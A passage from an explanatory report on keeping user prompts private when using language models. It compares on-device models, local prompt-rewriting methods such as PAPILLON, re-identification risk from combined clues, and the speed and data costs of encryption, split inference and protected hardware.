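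But the 35% is probably far too low, because the attacker learned from only about 880 examples and looked at each token separately. The figure is imprecise too, since the test set had only 221 tokens and results varied by about 10 points between runs. Cunningham also assumed that the operator doesn't know the weights of the desktop's layers, which for a public model means that the user must have altered them. Dong and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows the weights can do much better.

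### Models that run on phones and laptops

If a model on the user's device gives a good enough answer, there is no need to choose where to split a model between the device and the cloud. Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems* compares 39 small models for phones, with speeds measured on an iPhone 17 Pro and a Galaxy S26 Ultra, which have 12 GB of memory each. A model qualifies if it fits in 8 GB together with its working memory for a text of about 8,000 tokens. At half a byte per weight, that allows a little under 16 billion parameters. The quality score averages five tests, covering tool use, following instructions, factual knowledge, science and mathematics. The speed score is the time to read 1,024 tokens and write 256. Liquid AI, which makes some of the models, measured the speeds, although Artificial Analysis checked its method.

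Models on current phones are well below that limit. Google's Gemma 4 E2B for the Pixel 10 is a 3.11 GB package, according to Stegmüller's *Lokales KI-Modell*. Phone models have also become faster without new hardware. Google made Gemini Nano v3 more than 50% faster on the Pixel 9 by having it predict several tokens at once, which also saved 130 MB of memory, according to the Japanese news site ケータイ Watch in *Pixel 9/10のAI処理が50％高速化、130MBのメモリー節約と電池持ちを改善するグーグル「Gemini Nano v3」新技術とは* (2026).

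Apple gets around the memory limit by keeping most of the model in flash storage. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) examines the larger of Apple's two on-device models, which has 20 billion parameters but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. At half a byte per parameter, it needs 0.5 to 2 GB of memory instead of 10 GB. The model is part of macOS 27, so any script on a supported Mac can use it without sending the prompt off the device.

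How much quality a user loses by running a model locally depends on the task. *Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) compared GPT-4o with the open model Qwen2.5 7B, which would take up about 3.5 GB at half a byte per weight. On general requests such as summaries and translations, a language model acting as judge rated Qwen's answer at least as good as GPT-4o's 89.9% of the time. On medical exam questions, Qwen got 47.3% right and GPT-4o 79.5%. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 71.8% on the general requests and 34.0% on the medical questions. Both local and cloud models have improved since, so today's gap may be different. The results still suggest that a local model is enough for many everyday requests but a poor substitute on hard questions.

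### Removing private details before asking the cloud

A local model can also send a stronger cloud model only the information it needs. In *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024), the local model writes a new prompt without the private details, the cloud model answers it, and the local model combines that answer with the user's original request. The researchers tested this on 237 real prompts from WildChat that contained details such as names and employers. A language model judged whether each final answer was at least as good as the original from ChatGPT or GPT-4.

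| Method | Answers judged good enough | Private details sent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, full prompt | 88.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, details blanked out | 77.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 81.5% | None |
| PAPILLON with Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| PAPILLON with Llama 3.2 1B | 58.0% | 39.3% |
| PAPILLON with Mistral Small 22B | 85.3% | 27.4% |

Blanking out the details gave worse answers than never contacting the cloud. PAPILLON did better than the local model alone, but only by four points, or about nine prompts out of 237. The judge was also unreliable, since human raters agreed with only 65.4% of its "good enough" ratings. So it's not clear that this version of PAPILLON was worth the 7.5% of details it revealed.

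A larger local model didn't always protect more. Mistral Small was more careful with people's names than with nationalities or companies, and less careful when the details belonged to somebody other than the user, such as in a text to translate. The 0% for blanking out is true by definition, because the researchers took their list of private details from what the redaction had removed, so any detail it missed didn't count.

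Huang, Cao and Yang argue that a detail's type is a poor guide to whether it should go. A peanut allergy matters to someone asking for hiking snacks but not to someone asking for a program that renames files. They trained a three-billion-parameter model to rewrite prompts accordingly. Its reward is −1 if the rewrite reveals any sensitive detail that the task doesn't need. Otherwise it is:

reward = (share of needed details kept)^α × length factor

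The length factor is at most 1 and penalises padding. The exponent α is between 0 and 1, so the first few details kept add the most. With α = 0.5, for example, keeping a quarter of the details gives 0.5. Without the penalty for revealing details, the proportion of general-request rewrites that leaked rose from 8.0% to 49.7%.

In the table, "leaks" means the share of prompts that still contained at least one unneeded sensitive detail. Presidio is Microsoft's redaction tool, and PUFT is an earlier method that instructs a local model to rewrite prompts. Qwen2.5 7B generated the final answers for PAPILLON, PUFT and the trained rewriter.

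| Method | General requests: as good as GPT-4o | General requests: leaks | Medical questions: correct | Medical questions: leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B alone | 89.9% | None | 47.3% | None |
| Presidio | 89.2% | 89.6% | 64.2% | 1.8% |
| PAPILLON | 93.5% | 6.9% | 59.0% | 55.0% |
| PUFT | 96.0% | 7.6% | 49.0% | 20.3% |
| Trained rewriter | 95.3% | 8.0% | 62.0% | 4.2% |

The trained rewriter was the only method that did fairly well in all four columns. On medical questions, however, Presidio did slightly better on both measures, perhaps because GPT-4o wrote its final answers directly. Every method scored at least 15 points below the 79.5% that GPT-4o reached when given the full question.

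About 7% of all rewrites added a sensitive detail that wasn't in the original. In one case, the question was about a child who had turned pale while running, and the rewriter added a pet Chihuahua.

### Identifying people after the names are gone

Context can identify a person even when a prompt contains no names and no single detail would identify them. A common measure of this risk is k, the number of people who fit a description. In a city of a million people where 1% are nurses and 3% of those nurses are pregnant, "a pregnant nurse in this city" fits 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 300 people. If the user later mentions expecting twins, and 3% of the 300 are, only nine people fit.

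Huang, Cao and Yang asked a language model to look for this problem in the rewritten prompts. It flagged a risk of identification from combined clues in 50.8% of PAPILLON's rewrites, 39.6% of the trained rewriter's, 39.2% of PUFT's and 34.6% of Presidio's. These rates are far higher than most leak rates in the table, which came from matching known details one at a time. The model may have flagged too many prompts, since some clues were probably necessary for the task. The test also covered only one prompt at a time, while an operator can combine everything a user sends.

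*Beyond Direct Identifiers* (Li, Yu and Hirschberg, 2026) tries to make PAPILLON account for k. A language model estimates the share of people who fit each detail, given the earlier ones, and multiplies the shares as in the nurse example. An automatic procedure then adjusts the local model's instructions to improve the answers and k. With Llama 3.2 3B, the share of explicit details sent fell from 29.1% to 11.0% and answer quality rose from 54.2% to 67.4%. With Qwen2.5 7B, however, the share sent rose from 35.1% to 66.5% and quality fell. The procedure didn't penalise sending explicit details, and the score for k barely changed for most models. It was already close to the maximum, perhaps because the method assumes a crowd of 400 million people when it finds nothing to estimate. The estimates also depend on what a language model remembers about the population, and the researchers haven't checked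 them against real statistics.

Ganesh and colleagues argue that a flawed tool can be worse than none if people who feel protected share more. They still consider redaction reasonable for low-stakes uses, such as help with casual emails.

### Costs side by side

The figures below come from different models and machines, so they show only the rough size of each cost.

| Option | Work on the device | Data sent | Speed | What the operator learns |
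|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Almost none | About 4 kB per 1,000 tokens | Normal | The whole prompt and reply |
| Obfuscated images (Leroux and colleagues) | About 2% of the classifier's arithmetic | As much as the original image | Little change | The label and at least a blurred picture |
| Coded text with an altered model (AloePri) | Translating tokens, after hours or minutes of preparing the model | About as much as plain text | 19.6 ms per token instead of 19.1 | Prompt length and up to 25% of the tokens in its designers' tests |
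| Split inference (Mistral 7B) | 4 of 32 layers | 8.2 MB per 1,000 tokens of prompt | About 8 tokens a second, compared with 39 on the desktop card alone | Hidden states, which can reveal most or all of the prompt |
| Local rewriting | Two runs of a small model per request | A short text prompt | Cloud speed plus the two local runs | The rewritten prompt and any clues left in it |
| Homomorphic encryption (Bel-0) | Encrypting and decrypting | About 0.5 MB for a prompt of up to 128 tokens | 1.7 tokens a second | Size and timing, if each user has a private key |
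| Multiparty computation (BumbleBee) | A share of the whole calculation | 5.6 GB per token | About 14 minutes per token | Size and timing |
| Protected hardware | Checking the attestation | Slightly more than plain text | Usually less than 7% slower | Size and timing, unless someone breaks into the machine |
| Local model | Everything | Nothing | About 39 tokens a second for a 7-billion-parameter model on a desktop card | Nothing |
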